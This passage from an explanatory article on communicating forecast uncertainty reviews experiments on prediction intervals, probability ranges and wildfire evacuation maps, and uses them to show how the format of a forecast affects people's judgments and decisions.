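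Both answers make sense, because "certain" has two meanings. A forecaster can be certain that the river will crest somewhere between 40 and 60 feet but very uncertain where in that range it will crest. In a sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained both meanings to 105 students in Oslo, who found it somewhat more natural to link a wide interval with uncertainty. In another experiment, participants thought the team that gave the narrow interval had more expertise. An agency that widens its interval to be safe may therefore look less competent.

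Stating the probability that a range will contain the outcome helps a great deal. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) asked 250 Americans about two geologists who had predicted how far lava would flow. Neither geologist gave a probability, and 88% of participants thought the one with the narrower range was more certain. Another 248 people read about a flood, with a probability of 50% given for the narrow range and 90% for the wide one. Of these, 87% thought the geologist with the wider range was more certain. The two groups read about different hazards, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

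### Just outside the range

Once people know the outcome, they judge the forecast mainly by whether the outcome fell inside the interval, which Teigen and colleagues call the boundary effect. In the flood experiment, the narrow forecast gave a 50% chance that the water would spread 4–7 km, and the wide one a 90% chance that it would spread 2–9 km. The water then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on the group. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), participants gave the wide forecast an average of 6.1 and the narrow one 3.2.

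The two forecasts were compatible. A geologist who gives a 50% chance that the flood will extend 4–7 km also gives a 50% chance that it will fall outside that range, so a flood of 8 km isn't evidence of a mistake. The participants used the 50% to judge which geologist was more certain, but they seem to have disregarded it when judging who was right.

People can judge a forecast more by whether its range includes the outcome than by how close its best estimate was. In another experiment, 170 Norwegian students each read one of two forecasts for a flood that eventually spread 8 km. One gave 6 km as the most likely distance and a range of 5–7 km. The other gave 5 km and a range of 2–8 km. The second forecast's best estimate was further off, but students judged it more correct because its range included 8 km. Telling some students the chance that the range would include the actual distance, 70%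 for the narrow range and 90% for the wide one, made no significant difference. The gap in ratings between the two forecasts was larger among the more numerate students.

A direct comparison suggests that people generally rate a range higher than a point forecast, even though a point forecast has no boundary to cross. Teigen and colleagues told 180 students that one hydrologist expected a lake to rise by 40 cm and another by 20–60 cm. The point forecast scored higher only when the lake rose by exactly 40 cm. Its rating fell with each step away from that, while the range scored about equally well at 40, 50 and 60 cm. At 70 cm the range's rating dropped sharply but was still higher than the point forecast's. Ratings of the two hydrologists' expertise and trustworthiness followed a similar pattern.

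A narrow range thus makes an agency look expert when it issues a forecast, while a wide one protects it from criticism after a flood. These pressures have nothing to do with what the public needs to make decisions. Løhre and colleagues suggest publishing a narrow and a wide interval together, though they admit that this makes a complicated message even more complicated.

One change of wording removed the boundary effect. Teigen and colleagues gave 195 students the range of 20–60 cm and asked them to complete a hydrologist's statement that the lake "can" rise by a certain amount. Most wrote 60 cm, the top of the range. When the lake rose by 70 cm, they still judged the statement fairly accurate, because "can rise by 60 cm" does not rule out 70. But this wording doesn't show how likely 60 cm is, so it can only supplement the numbers.

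### A flood crest and a levee

Suppose a river forecaster expects a crest of 49 feet at a town whose levee is 53 feet high. The forecaster's past errors follow a bell curve, and 80% of them were no larger than 3 feet, so the 80% prediction interval is 46–52 feet. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is therefore 3/1.28, or about 2.3 feet. The forecaster can use this to calculate the interval for any other percentage.

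| Coverage | Interval | Chance of a higher crest | Is 53 feet inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.4–50.6 feet | 25% | No |
| 80% | 46–52 feet | 10% | No |
| 90% | 45.1–52.9 feet | 5% | No |
| 95% | 44.4–53.6 feet | 2.5% | Yes |

All four rows describe the same forecast, which gives the river about a 4% chance of topping the levee. A mayor who sees the 80% interval and takes 52 feet for the maximum will think the town has a foot to spare. A point forecast of 49 feet would make the levee look safer still. If sandbags would cost $400,000 and prevent $40 million of damage, the town's action threshold is 1%, so the mayor should order them.

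The 95% interval includes the levee's height, but it can lead readers in a town with a lower levee to overestimate the chance of flooding. If the levee were 51 feet high, the true chance would be about 20%, but a reader who thought all heights in the interval were equally likely would put it at about 29%.

If the river then crests at 52.5 feet, the levee holds, but people who saw the 80% interval will probably say the forecast failed. They would probably say it succeeded if the agency had published the 90% interval instead.

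The agency can spare the mayor most of this guesswork by giving the chance that the river will top the levee. It could announce that the river will most likely crest at about 49 feet, that there is an 80% chance of a crest between 46 and 52 feet and a 10% chance of a higher one, and that the chance of water coming over the 53-foot levee is about 4%. Including the chance of a higher crest makes it harder to mistake 52 feet for a limit. People may still blame the agency if the river crests at 52.5 feet, since participants in the flood experiments judged forecasts by whether the crest fell inside the range, even when they knew the probability that it would.

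The 4% is also less reliable than the 80%, because it depends on how often very large errors occur, and forecasters have few of those to learn from. With the errors assumed here, a crest as far above the forecast as the one at East Grand Forks would have a chance of about 1 in 90, and even the 95% interval would not have included it.

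## Giving a range of probabilities

Forecasters can also give a range for the probability itself. If an agency forecasts that a river will crest between 46 and 52 feet, one measurement will show whether the crest fell inside the range. A forecast of "a 10–40% chance that the fire will reach the town" is harder to check, because a single fire cannot show whether the chance was 10%, 25% or 40%.

### What the two ends stand for

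The ends of a probability range may come from different models. In September 2016, more than 150 small earthquakes struck near Bombay Beach, California, close to the southern end of the San Andreas Fault. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, asked the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel of scientists, to assess the swarm. The panel used several models and put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the next week at 0.03–1.0%, a range whose upper end is about 33 times its lower end.

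A range can also reflect how little the experts know. After a deadly eruption on the New Zealand volcano Whakaari/White Island on 9 December 2019, scientists at the research institute GNS Science met daily to judge the chance of another. On 18 December they put it at 20–40% for the next 24 hours. *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption* (Deligne, 2019) explained that several factors could lead to an eruption, all of them difficult to forecast.

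A range may also be a category on a scale, like the 10–40% band that the wildfire maps of Matzen and colleagues showed in place of a more precise figure. A typical case may not lie in the middle of the category, though readers might assume it does. In the USGS record of small fires, those given a 20–30% chance of growing large did so 20.6% of the time, barely above the bottom of the range.

A range such as "10–40%" looks the same in all three cases. One expert interviewed for *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) said that people who see a value with some uncertainty often do not know whether they are looking at all the results or at a statistical summary. *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 89 studies and found that people understood uncertain findings better when the message explained the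 reason for the uncertainty, and understood ranges better when both a lower and an upper number were given. A fire agency could say, "Our models put the chance between 10% and 40%, mainly because their forecasts of tonight's wind differ."

### The objection to a range

Some theorists object to giving a range for a probability, because a probability already expresses uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues mention that a US penny lands heads about half the time when flipped, but reportedly only about 20% of the time when spun on its edge. Suppose someone has flipped or spun a penny and covered it, and you don't know which they did. If both seem equally likely to you, your chance of heads is the average of the two figures, 35%. You could also give a range of 20–50%, but you need only the 35% to decide whether to bet on heads.

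The usual argument for giving a range is that two people can both say 35% and know very different amounts. Someone who has seen a bent coin land heads in 3,500 of 10,000 flips will hardly change that figure after another flip. Someone who knows much less about the coin might also say 35%, but would change it to 20% or 50% after learning how the coin was tossed. A range shows people how far the figure might move, which is useful if they can wait for more information before acting.

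A more technical objection is that ranges are hard to score in a way that rewards honesty. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. One such rule counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% can expect an average penalty of 0.16 for saying so, but 0.17 for saying 10% or 30%. Theorists have proved that, in the standard setting, no rule gives forecasters the same incentive to state ranges honestly. Part of the difficulty is that a forecaster who always says "0–100%" can never be wrong.

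*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) reaches the same negative result when the forecaster and the user do not communicate, and then proposes a way around it. The user has to reduce a range to a single figure to act on it, for example by taking the midpoint or the upper end. Under the proposal, the user tells the forecaster only how likely they are to use each method, then picks one at random. Since the forecaster's score could depend on either end of the range, the forecaster does best by stating the whole range honestly. An agency that writes for the public is in a similar position, because some readers will rely on the lower end and others on the upper.

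### What readers picture inside the range

In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) ran three studies on how likely people think each value in a numerical range is, and found that the answers varied widely. According to van der Bles and colleagues, most people who saw only the two ends of the range pictured either a flat distribution, in which every value is equally likely, or a bell curve. Some pictured a U shape, in which values near the ends are the most likely. People seemed to picture similar distributions for ranges of outcomes and ranges of probabilities.

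In the 2015 studies, more numerate people were more likely to picture a bell curve, but in Rinne and Mazzocco's rainfall experiment they were more likely to picture a flat distribution. The studies may have measured different things, because the 2015 participants indicated the shape they perceived, whereas Rinne and Mazzocco inferred it from students' estimates. Neither result suggests that an agency can rely on numerate readers to judge the distribution within a range correctly.

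When Dieckmann and colleagues included a best estimate, more people pictured a bell curve, and answers varied less. Simple graphics, such as a picture of the curve, also reduced the variation. However, a bell curve does not suit every range of probabilities. If three models give 10%, 15% and 40%, there is no particular reason to think the middle of the range is right. An agency should add a best estimate only if it has one, and should not assume this is halfway between the ends of the range.

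The midpoint can be especially misleading for rare events. The midpoint of the two earthquake figures, 0.03% and 1.0%, is about 0.5%, which is 17 times the lower figure but only half the upper one. Their geometric mean is about 0.17%, which is about six times the lower figure and one-sixth of the upper one. Readers could take either value as the middle of the range, but the midpoint is about three times the geometric mean.

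People may not use a best estimate even when they are given one. In early research described by van der Bles and colleagues, Johnson and Slovic told members of the American public that the most likely cancer risk from a chemical in drinking water was 1 in a million, with a possible range of zero to 10 in a million. About half the respondents thought the highest number was the correct one.

Ranges can also make people worry more. In focus groups run by Han and colleagues (also described by van der Bles and colleagues), most people found a colon cancer risk "somewhere between 5% and 13%" more worrying than a risk of 9%. In a follow-up study, a range given in text again increased worry, but a range shown on a bar graph reduced it. A further experiment found no significant difference between text alone and text with a graph, so the effect of the graph is uncertain.

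Forecasters can also label the uncertainty as high or low. Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Making sense of uncertainty*, found that such labels can draw attention to uncertainty that people might overlook in a complex numerical display. But people who saw numerical ranges did better when asked about a specific possible outcome. Some participants also gave the labels so much weight that their choices conflicted with their own values.

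### Choosing the convenient end

A range without a best estimate lets readers choose the figure that fits a conclusion they already favour, which is a form of motivated reasoning. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's worldviews and motivations affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought more likely. *Investigating single bound probability estimates, motivated reasoning, and motivated memory* (Pearson, 2018) gives the example of a sea-level rise forecast, where people who doubt climate change may argue for the low end of the range and people who accept it may favour the high end.

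The effect remained after Dieckmann and colleagues accounted for numeracy and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), so poor understanding alone did not explain it. It was weaker when the message made the correct interpretation clear. This is a strong argument for stating a best estimate, which leaves readers less room to choose a value within the range.

The studies do not show how large the effect would be in a wildfire. People near a fire may also favour one end of a range, as the participants did, but for practical reasons rather than the political ones that divide people over climate change. For example, someone who dreads moving elderly parents may settle on the 10% in "10–40%", while an anxious neighbour settles on the 40%.

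Journalists also report only one end of a range. *California Issues One-week Earthquake Advisory for San Andreas Fault* (Stein and Jacobson, 2016) quotes the USGS's full range for the Bombay Beach swarm, "1 in 3000 to 1 in 100". Gizmodo (2016) described the risk as "as high as 1 in 100", and its caption said that the USGS estimated a 1 in 100 chance. When the USGS lowered the range to 0.006–0.2% on 30 September, Pasadena Now reported that the lower figure was about equal to the average chance of such an earthquake. The upper figure was about 33 times that average, so a reader's impression of the danger would have depended on which end they relied on.

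Publishing only one end of a range also influences how readers interpret a forecast. Pearson describes experiments by Hohle and Teigen (2018) in which people thought an expert who gave an event an "over 50%" chance expected it to happen, but an expert who said "under 70%" did not. People also assume the probability is close to the stated number, taking "over 50%" to mean about 52% on average. "At least 10%" and "up to 40%" could both describe the wildfire forecast, but readers would probably take the first to mean little more than 10% and the second to mean a little under 40%.

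### An action threshold inside the range

Suppose a sawmill lies in the path of a fire and the workers have already left. Trucking out the timber would cost $30,000 and save $100,000 worth of it if the fire came, so the owner's action threshold is 30%. The forecast is a 10–40% chance that the fire will reach the mill by tomorrow night.

| Figure the owner relies on | Expected loss if the timber stays | Decision |
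|---|---|---|
| Lower end, 10% | $10,000 | Leave the timber |
| Midpoint, 25% | $25,000 | Leave the timber |
| Upper end, 40% | $40,000 | Move the timber |

The sawmill owner needs only the average of the range of probabilities, because the expected loss depends only on that figure. The average is 25% for any symmetrical distribution across the range, whether it is flat, a bell curve or a U shape. The mayor with the 53-foot levee had a range of outcomes instead, and needed to know how the chances decreased towards the end of it.

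A range of probabilities is more useful with a best estimate, because the range alone can leave a decision open. Suppose a fire would destroy $100,000 worth of timber, and moving the timber beforehand would cost the owner $30,000. If the agency says "most likely about 20%, but possibly anywhere from 10% to 40%", the expected loss is $20,000 and the owner should leave the timber where it is. If the agency gives the same range but says "most likely about 35%", the expected loss is $35,000 and the owner should move it. An owner who was given only the range might act on the upper end, and if the best estimate was 20%, would spend $30,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000.

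The rest of the range becomes useful if the owner can wait. Suppose the best estimate is 25%, and a new wind forecast at noon will change it to either 10% or 40%, with equal chances. Moving the timber now costs $30,000, and leaving it in place regardless of the new forecast has an expected cost of $25,000. If there will still be time to load the trucks after noon, the owner can wait and move the timber only if the estimate rises to 40%. Half the time the owner pays $30,000 to move it, and the other half the owner leaves it, with an expected loss of $10,000. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of $20,000, which is $5,000 less than leaving the timber regardless. It would save nothing if the agency were sure of the 25% and expected no new information.

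None of this matters when the whole range is above the threshold, as it was for the household with a threshold of 5% and as it is for most wildfire evacuation decisions.

### Credibility after an unlikely event

Agencies may hope that a range will protect them if an unlikely event happens. Jenkins and colleagues tested this in the two experiments that followed their volcano study. Participants read a geologist's forecast of how far a forest fire or a flood would spread, then learned that it had spread that far. They rated the geologist's expertise and trustworthiness from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome, and the researchers averaged the two into a credibility score.

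| Participants | Hazard | Formats compared | Loss of credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 291 | Volcano | "Unlikely", "20% likelihood", or both in either order | Largest for the word alone, smallest for the number alone |
| 243 | Forest fire or flood | "Unlikely", "20% likelihood" or "10–30% likelihood" | Largest for the word, with no significant difference between the numbers |
| 246 | Forest fire or flood | "20% likelihood", "10–30% likelihood" or "15–25% likelihood" | No significant difference |

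Before the outcome, the format had no consistent effect on credibility in any of the experiments. An agency that tested its wording only before an event would therefore have missed the weakness of "unlikely". Every format lost some credibility after the outcome, but ranges did no better or worse than single figures, although Jenkins and colleagues had expected ranges to lose less. They suggest that readers may reduce a range to a single point because people can't act imprecisely. Another possibility is that a range makes the forecaster seem more honest but less expert, and the two effects cancel out.

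In the third experiment, less numerate participants lowered their ratings of the geologist by 1.07 points for the fire and 0.62 for the flood, more than other participants did. Jenkins and colleagues are cautious about this result because most of their participants were fairly numerate.

The format also had little effect on what people said they would do. In the volcano experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate a city 3 km from the volcano. Many explained that it was better to be safe than sorry, and evacuating had no downside for them in the experiment. In the other two experiments, participants were willing to pay more for home insurance after the event, but the increase did not differ significantly between formats.

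Ranges had an advantage in an earlier study of intelligence forecasts, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic's *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (2010). Participants read mock intelligence reports that gave either a single probability or a range. Once they knew the outcome, they tended to blame the source less and find it more credible if it had given a range. Jenkins and colleagues note that the forecasts were about a terrorist attack. Readers may expect intelligence analysts to be unsure of their figures, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show whether this explains the results.

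In surveys, opinions of ranges are also mixed. Van der Bles and colleagues describe research by Johnson on environmental health risks, in which 25–49% of participants thought a range showed honesty and competence, and 8–20% thought it showed dishonesty and incompetence. On this evidence, an agency risks little by publishing a range but can still expect some criticism.

### When a single figure serves better

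A range is worth publishing when the experts' doubt could change what people do, as it did for the sawmill owner who could wait until noon. Publishing a range is also more honest when models disagree and nobody has good grounds for preferring one. Participants in one of the intelligence studies thought a range was more useful for decisions when the probability was high and a single figure more useful when it was low.

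A single rounded figure is better when people have to act at once, or when the range is too narrow to affect their decision. Few households would treat a 15–25% chance differently from "about 20%". If the range is only a category and the agency has a more precise figure, it can publish that instead. When it has both a range and a best estimate, it should give the best estimate first, as in "about 20%, though it could be as low as 10% or as high as 40%". This also avoids giving a range without its central figure, which lowered trust in the number in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues.

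Agencies have used both forms. When another swarm struck near the San Andreas Fault in 2020, USGS (2020) put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the next week at less than 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 10,000 in a typical week. This is much easier to follow than a range from 0.03% to 1%, and the comparison shows that the danger had risen. But "less than" draws attention to the chance that the earthquake won't happen, and the figure doesn't show how far the models disagreed.

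In New Zealand, the wording of a forecast changed even though the numbers stayed fairly steady. Two days after the eruption, GNS Science's *Latest calculations show “medium likelihood” of Whakaari/White Island eruption* (2019) gave a 40–60% chance of another within 24 hours, up from 0.1–0.2% in October. On 15 December, the monitoring service GeoNet still described the chance, now 30–45%, as a "medium likelihood". A day later the range was 30–40%, and Deligne called an eruption "unlikely". The upper end had dropped by only five percentage points, but someone following the words would have thought the volcano had become much safer. By late January the scientists gave a single figure, a 1% chance in any 24-hour period, according to RNZ's *Lava visible on Whakaari/White Island, but eruption unlikely* (2020).

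Deligne acknowledged that the December figures might seem high, since the volcano had not erupted again. If the chance of an eruption had been 30% on each of seven independent days, the chance of a quiet week would have been only about 8%. But the experts had the same doubts about the same volcano each morning, so the days were not independent, and one quiet week cannot show that the ranges were wrong.

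These releases record what scientists told the public but not what people understood or did, so evidence about what people understand still comes mainly from experiments with imaginary events. Of the 89 studies that Kause and colleagues reviewed, only seven used nationally representative samples, and most recruited students or people online.

During the 2016 swarm, Cal OES also misreported the panel's range to the public. It published 0.03–1.0% as the chance of another earthquake of at least magnitude 4.3, but the range was for an earthquake of at least magnitude 7. The chance of the smaller earthquake was about 30%. A study by McBride and colleagues (2019), cited by CEPEC, found that the mistake understated the hazard by a factor of 500. That is far more than the 33-fold difference between the ends of the range. Cal OES corrected the notice on 30 September, when nearly all of the week's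 extra risk had passed.

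## Showing wildfire probability ranges in text and on maps

A fire agency can state a range such as 10–40% in a sentence or draw it on a map as a probability band. The map also shows details that the sentence lacks, such as the distance to the fire and whether a house is near the edge of its band. Researchers have compared the two formats by asking volunteers to decide repeatedly whether to leave a house near a wildfire.

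### Deciding with and without a time limit

Cheong, Bleisch and colleagues tested 180 people in Melbourne with five kinds of map and a text version (*Evaluating the impact of visualization of wildfire hazard upon decision-making under uncertainty*, 2016). The map formats included different hues, lighter and darker shades, transparency, and solid and dashed borders, according to *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020). Participants chose whether to stay or leave, and their pay depended on how well they did.

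Each of the three experiments was harder than the last. In the first, people could take their time, and the format made little difference to their performance. According to the University of Melbourne's *Red Alert*, they had five seconds for each decision in the second and had to do another task at the same time in the third. Under time pressure, people did best with a map that used a spectrum of hues, while the text and the simplified borders were among the worst formats. Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning* that the hues also beat designs closer to cartographic principles, such as a scale from light to dark.

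Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2023) report in *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns* that, without time pressure, Cheong's participants evacuated more often and made the correct decision more often after reading numbers in text than after seeing a map. The advantage was probably modest, since Cheong and colleagues concluded that the format hardly mattered without time pressure. In the 2024 wildfire experiments, which had no time limit, Matzen and colleagues found that people typically responded faster to text than to maps, so slow reading may not explain why text did so badly under time pressure.

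People in the 2020 study picked helicopter landing sites in the mountains, and neither a time limit nor information about uncertainty affected their accuracy. Map design can still matter under pressure, though. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* describes a test in which 81 people near a New Zealand volcano made more cautious decisions under pressure with maps that graded the ground from low to high hazard than with maps that showed discrete hazard footprints.

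### A game with a 35% threshold

Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States based their experiments on Cheong's task. A volunteer earns 5 cents each time they leave a house that burns or stay in one that survives. Evacuating costs 2 cents, and staying in a house that burns costs 10 cents.

Let *p* be the chance that the house burns. Someone who leaves always pays 2 cents and earns 5 cents with probability *p*, so the average payoff in cents is

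5*p* − 2.

Someone who stays earns 5 cents with probability 1 − *p* and loses 10 cents with probability *p*, for an average of

5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p*.

Leaving pays better than staying when 5*p* − 2 is greater than 5 − 15*p*, which is when *p* is above 35%. At 30%, staying gains half a cent on average and leaving loses half a cent. At 40%, leaving breaks even on average and staying loses a cent. If the chances come in steps of 10%, the best strategy is to leave at 40% or higher. Volunteers knew the payoffs but not this strategy.

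The game's 35% threshold for leaving is much higher than most households would have in a real fire. With only the 2-cent cost and the 10-cent loss, the usual cost-loss rule would put it at 20%. The 5-cent reward for a correct choice raises it to 35%, because people who leave a house that survives miss out on the reward. Real evacuees forfeit no such prize. A format that gets more people to leave is therefore better in this game only when the chance is above 35%, whereas a household with a 5% threshold should leave at much lower probabilities.

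### The same chance in icons and in numbers

Matzen and colleagues (2023) gave volunteers a single probability rather than a range. Some trials stated it as a frequency, such as "a 60 in 100 chance". Others showed an icon array, a grid of symbols in which the coloured share equals the probability. The grids had 10 or 100 icons, which were plain squares or small houses, some of them on fire. The burning houses were grouped or scattered at random.

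The 50 people in the first experiment evacuated more often when they saw icons than when they read the equivalent numbers. The difference appeared when the chance of the house burning was intermediate, since nearly everyone agreed about what to do when it was very high or very low. Scattering the icons raised evacuation further, but only when the grid had 100 icons and the icons were squares. When the icons were in order, people evacuated less often with 100 icons than with 10, perhaps because the larger grid showed more safe houses.

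People took about two seconds per decision, too little time to count scattered icons. They were estimating the share, and probably overestimating it.

A second experiment, with 48 other people, used 100-icon grids showing probabilities slightly above or below the round numbers. With ordered icons, volunteers evacuated 25% of the time when the chance was 38–39% and 42% of the time when it was 41–42%. The extra icons began a new row, which may have made a tiny increase look important. With scattered icons, the evacuation rate at 41–42% was 60%.

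Leaving was the best choice in all of these cases, because even 38% is above the threshold. Icons therefore improved decisions here, though scattered icons may have done so by exaggerating the risk. Only 4 of the 98 volunteers made the same decisions in every format. One followed the best strategy, and the other three waited until the chance reached 50%.

For rare fires, numbers may be more alarming than pictures. In the poster *Concrete Visualizations Increase Perception of Low-Probability Wildfire Risks*, Xu, Padilla and McCauley compared numbers, icons and bars. People perceived the most risk with numbers, but their estimates were the least accurate. The researchers attribute this to denominator neglect, in which people notice the number of bad outcomes but pay too little attention to the total. Icons raised perceived risk more than bars did and gave the most accurate estimates. The chances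 in the Sandia experiments started at 10%, so the results provide little evidence about how people perceive a risk of 1 in 1,000.

### Sentences against maps

In the 2024 experiments, Matzen and colleagues compared sentences that gave the probability range for the house, such as 40–50%, with maps that marked it with an X. The maps had three, six or nine bands, so the ranges were 30, 15 or 10 percentage points wide. Each volunteer made 135 decisions. The researchers rotated the same maps through every colour scheme, so neither the shape of the fire nor the position of the house could explain differences between schemes.

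The first experiment, with 96 people, used four designs. Two gave each band a different hue, and one of these used duller colours meant to signal greater uncertainty. The third was a contour map with lines between the bands and an orange gradient that faded outwards. The fourth was a blue overlay that became more transparent as the risk fell.

Text led to more evacuation than the maps did, and the transparent overlay led to the least. Using a duller palette instead of the ordinary hues made no significant difference. A second experiment, with 72 people, compared blue and orange versions of the overlay and the contour map to test whether blue was a poor colour for fire. Colour had little effect, and people still tended to stay when they saw a transparent overlay. The third experiment, with 80 people, added black borders to the overlay and removed the lines from some contour maps.

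The table shows the ranges in which people evacuated significantly less often with a transparent overlay than with text.

| Width of range | Blue overlay, first experiment | Both overlays, second experiment | Orange overlay, third experiment | Orange overlay with borders, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 40–70% | None | 10–40% | 10–40% |
| 15 points | 25–55% | 40–55% | 25–55% | 25–55% |
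| 10 points | 20–70% | 40–70% | 30–80% | 30–70% |

At probabilities above 40%, every difference meant that more volunteers stayed when leaving paid better. Borders raised evacuation somewhat, but not significantly. Removing the contour lines usually had no significant effect either, although it lowered evacuation in the 40–70% band of the three-band maps.

The gap between maps and text was largest with the narrowest bands. Matzen and colleagues had expected it to shrink as the bands narrowed, because a house's position within a 10-point band adds little information. This was mainly because of the transparent overlays. Nine grades of transparency are hard to tell apart, especially when the faintest blend into a pale background. Adding borders should have solved that problem, but the gap remained.

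In a statistical model of all three experiments, Matzen and colleagues found that the distance from the house to the centre of the highest-risk band mattered more than the map's design. Distance accounted for 52% of the variation that the model could explain, differences in risk unrelated to distance for 38%, and the choice of hues, contours or transparency for about 1%. The design had little influence on most decisions because the right choice was obvious at both extremes. It mattered mainly in the middle bands, where people were unsure.

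The gradient without contour lines looked the same whether its legend divided it into three, six or nine ranges, and the number of ranges made no difference to how often people left. This is another sign that people relied more on the picture than on the legend.

### Whether readers act on the upper end

Matzen and colleagues suggest that people who read a range base their decision on its upper end. When the bands were wide, map readers were less likely to leave if the house was near a band's outer edge, where the risk was lower. Text readers, who could not see the house's position, left more often on average, as if they assumed the risk was at the top of the range.

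This explanation fits poorly with the results for the lowest range, 10–40%. In the first experiment, volunteers almost always stayed when they saw this range, whether in text or on a map. If they had acted on the 40%, leaving would have been the better choice, because the threshold for leaving was 35%.

The upper-end explanation could still be right if people had a higher cut-off of their own, such as the 50% that three of the consistent volunteers used in 2023. A person with that cut-off who looked only at the upper end would stay at 10–40% and leave at 40–70%. But someone who used the midpoints, 25% and 55%, would do the same, so the choices in the wide bands can't be used to tell which method people followed.

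A better test would first measure each person's cut-off, then compare a range of 20–30% with one of 10–40%, which has the same midpoint of 25%. Until someone runs that test, an agency should not assume people will treat "10–40%" as a warning of 40%. Staying at 10–40% was sensible only because the game's threshold was above the average chance of 25%.

In the game, a house's position within a band did not help players decide whether to leave, because the threshold for leaving was almost at the edge of a band. A house near the outer edge of the 40–70% band had a 40–50% chance of burning. Map readers correctly saw that this was below the band's average, but some then stayed when they should have left. Position would help the household with horses more, because it could not decide from the range of 10–40% alone. A map might show that its house is near the 40% edge, where the chance is above its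 threshold. This works only if the chance falls steadily from one side of the band to the other, as it did on the experimental maps.

### Darker bands and lower risks

The transparent overlays may have this effect because pale colours look safe. Earlier research found a "dark-is-more" bias, in which people assume that darker colours stand for larger quantities. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) tested whether this bias would affect the same evacuation decisions even when a legend gave the probability for every colour.

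The first experiment used a scale from pale yellow to dark brown, and its analysis covered the decisions of 96 people. Half of the maps used dark colours for high risk, and the other half reversed the scale. The next two experiments, with 60 people each, shuffled the colours so that light and dark bands alternated. The highest-risk band was light in one version and dark in the other. The third experiment put these bands on a dark background.

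| Map | Evacuation rate on maps | Evacuation rate with text |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk bands lighter, no borders | 57% | 66% |
| Low-risk bands lighter, borders | 60% | 66% |
| Low-risk bands darker, no borders | 63% | 66% |
| Low-risk bands darker, borders | 61% | 66% |
| Striped, light background | 61% and 62% | 67% |
| Striped, dark background | 64% and 62% | 65% |

If trials are spread evenly over the nine levels of risk, the best strategy is to evacuate on about 67% of them. People evacuated on 63% of trials with the reversed scale and 57% with the ordinary one, but the extra evacuations came mainly at low risk levels, where staying was the better choice. The overall evacuation rate can therefore move closer to the ideal while individual decisions get worse.

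Borders nearly eliminated the difference between the two scales. This could have meant that people simply had trouble telling pale bands apart, so Matzen tried the stripes. Neighbouring stripes contrast strongly even without borders, yet people still left more often when a given level of risk was shown in a dark colour. People left at similar overall rates with the two striped versions because each contains both light and dark bands. Some volunteers were even more cautious in a dark band than in a light one with a higher probability.

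The dark background weakened the effect but did not remove it. People were more likely to leave a house in a light band when the background was dark, perhaps because the overlay looked darker there. The background made no significant difference for dark bands. The gap between text and maps was also no longer significant.

### Why pictures both raised and lowered evacuation

The icon arrays made people leave more often than numbers did, while the maps made them leave less often than text did. This is probably because the two kinds of picture contain different information. An icon array shows only the probability, often with burning houses that make the danger easy to imagine. A map also shows the distance to the fire, so a house far from the darkest area looks safe. The map's colours can make the same probability look smaller.

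The ranges themselves probably don't explain why map readers decided differently from text readers. Matzen and colleagues describe a stock-buying task by Bisantz and colleagues in which people were more cautious when they saw wide probability ranges as pictures, but decided more like people who saw numbers when the ranges were narrow. With the wildfire maps, narrower ranges moved decisions further from those of text readers. The stock pictures showed no geography, so people could not judge a stock safe by its distance from a danger.

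In Cheong's experiments, people evacuated slightly more often with maps that used transparency than with maps that used hue, the opposite of Matzen's result at Sandia. Cheong's overlay was grey and Matzen's first one was blue. The grey could have looked darker and therefore more dangerous, but nobody has tested this.

People's preference for a map is a poor guide to how well they will decide with it. None of the 80 people in the third experiment of 2024 preferred the transparent overlay without borders, and it also led to too few evacuations. By contrast, when Cheong and colleagues asked 58 students to plan delivery routes through a flood, the less popular symbols were associated with slower responses and safer routes. Cheong and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to a map that takes more effort to read. That effort may be acceptable for a flood planner but harmful for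 a family with five minutes to decide whether to evacuate.

### Small stakes and repeated choices

Volunteers in the Sandia experiments had little money at stake. In 2024, they earned an average bonus of $1.59 for 135 decisions. If the true chance of burning is taken as the midpoint of each 10-point range, the best strategy would earn about $1.91 on average, and always leaving would earn about $1.01. At a 45% chance of burning, wrongly staying cost an average of 2 cents. The payments gave volunteers some reason to read the legend, but volunteers didn't face the tradeoffs of a real evacuation, such as a parent's safety against a traffic jam.

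The volunteers were American workers on Amazon's online job site, chosen for their good records on earlier tasks. Only 12 of the 248 in the 2024 experiments had ever evacuated because of a natural disaster. After every decision, they saw whether the house burned and then started again with another fire, which gave them practice that real residents lack. The researchers could not control the brightness of the volunteers' screens, which can affect how visible faint overlays are, though the public will also see warnings on varied screens.

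Because of these limits, the experiments give little idea of how many people would leave in a real fire. The comparisons between formats are more reliable because the same people made decisions with several designs, and the effect of lightness appeared in repeated experiments.

Maps are also meant to help people choose a safe road, which an evacuation rate doesn't measure. To choose one, people need to know the fire's location, direction and distance. *A scoping review of wildfire smoke risk communications* describes a survey in which residents judged these more accurately from maps than from text warnings, although some complex maps took longer to read. Most respondents were aged 50–69, and nearly two-thirds used maps every day, so other residents might find maps harder to use.

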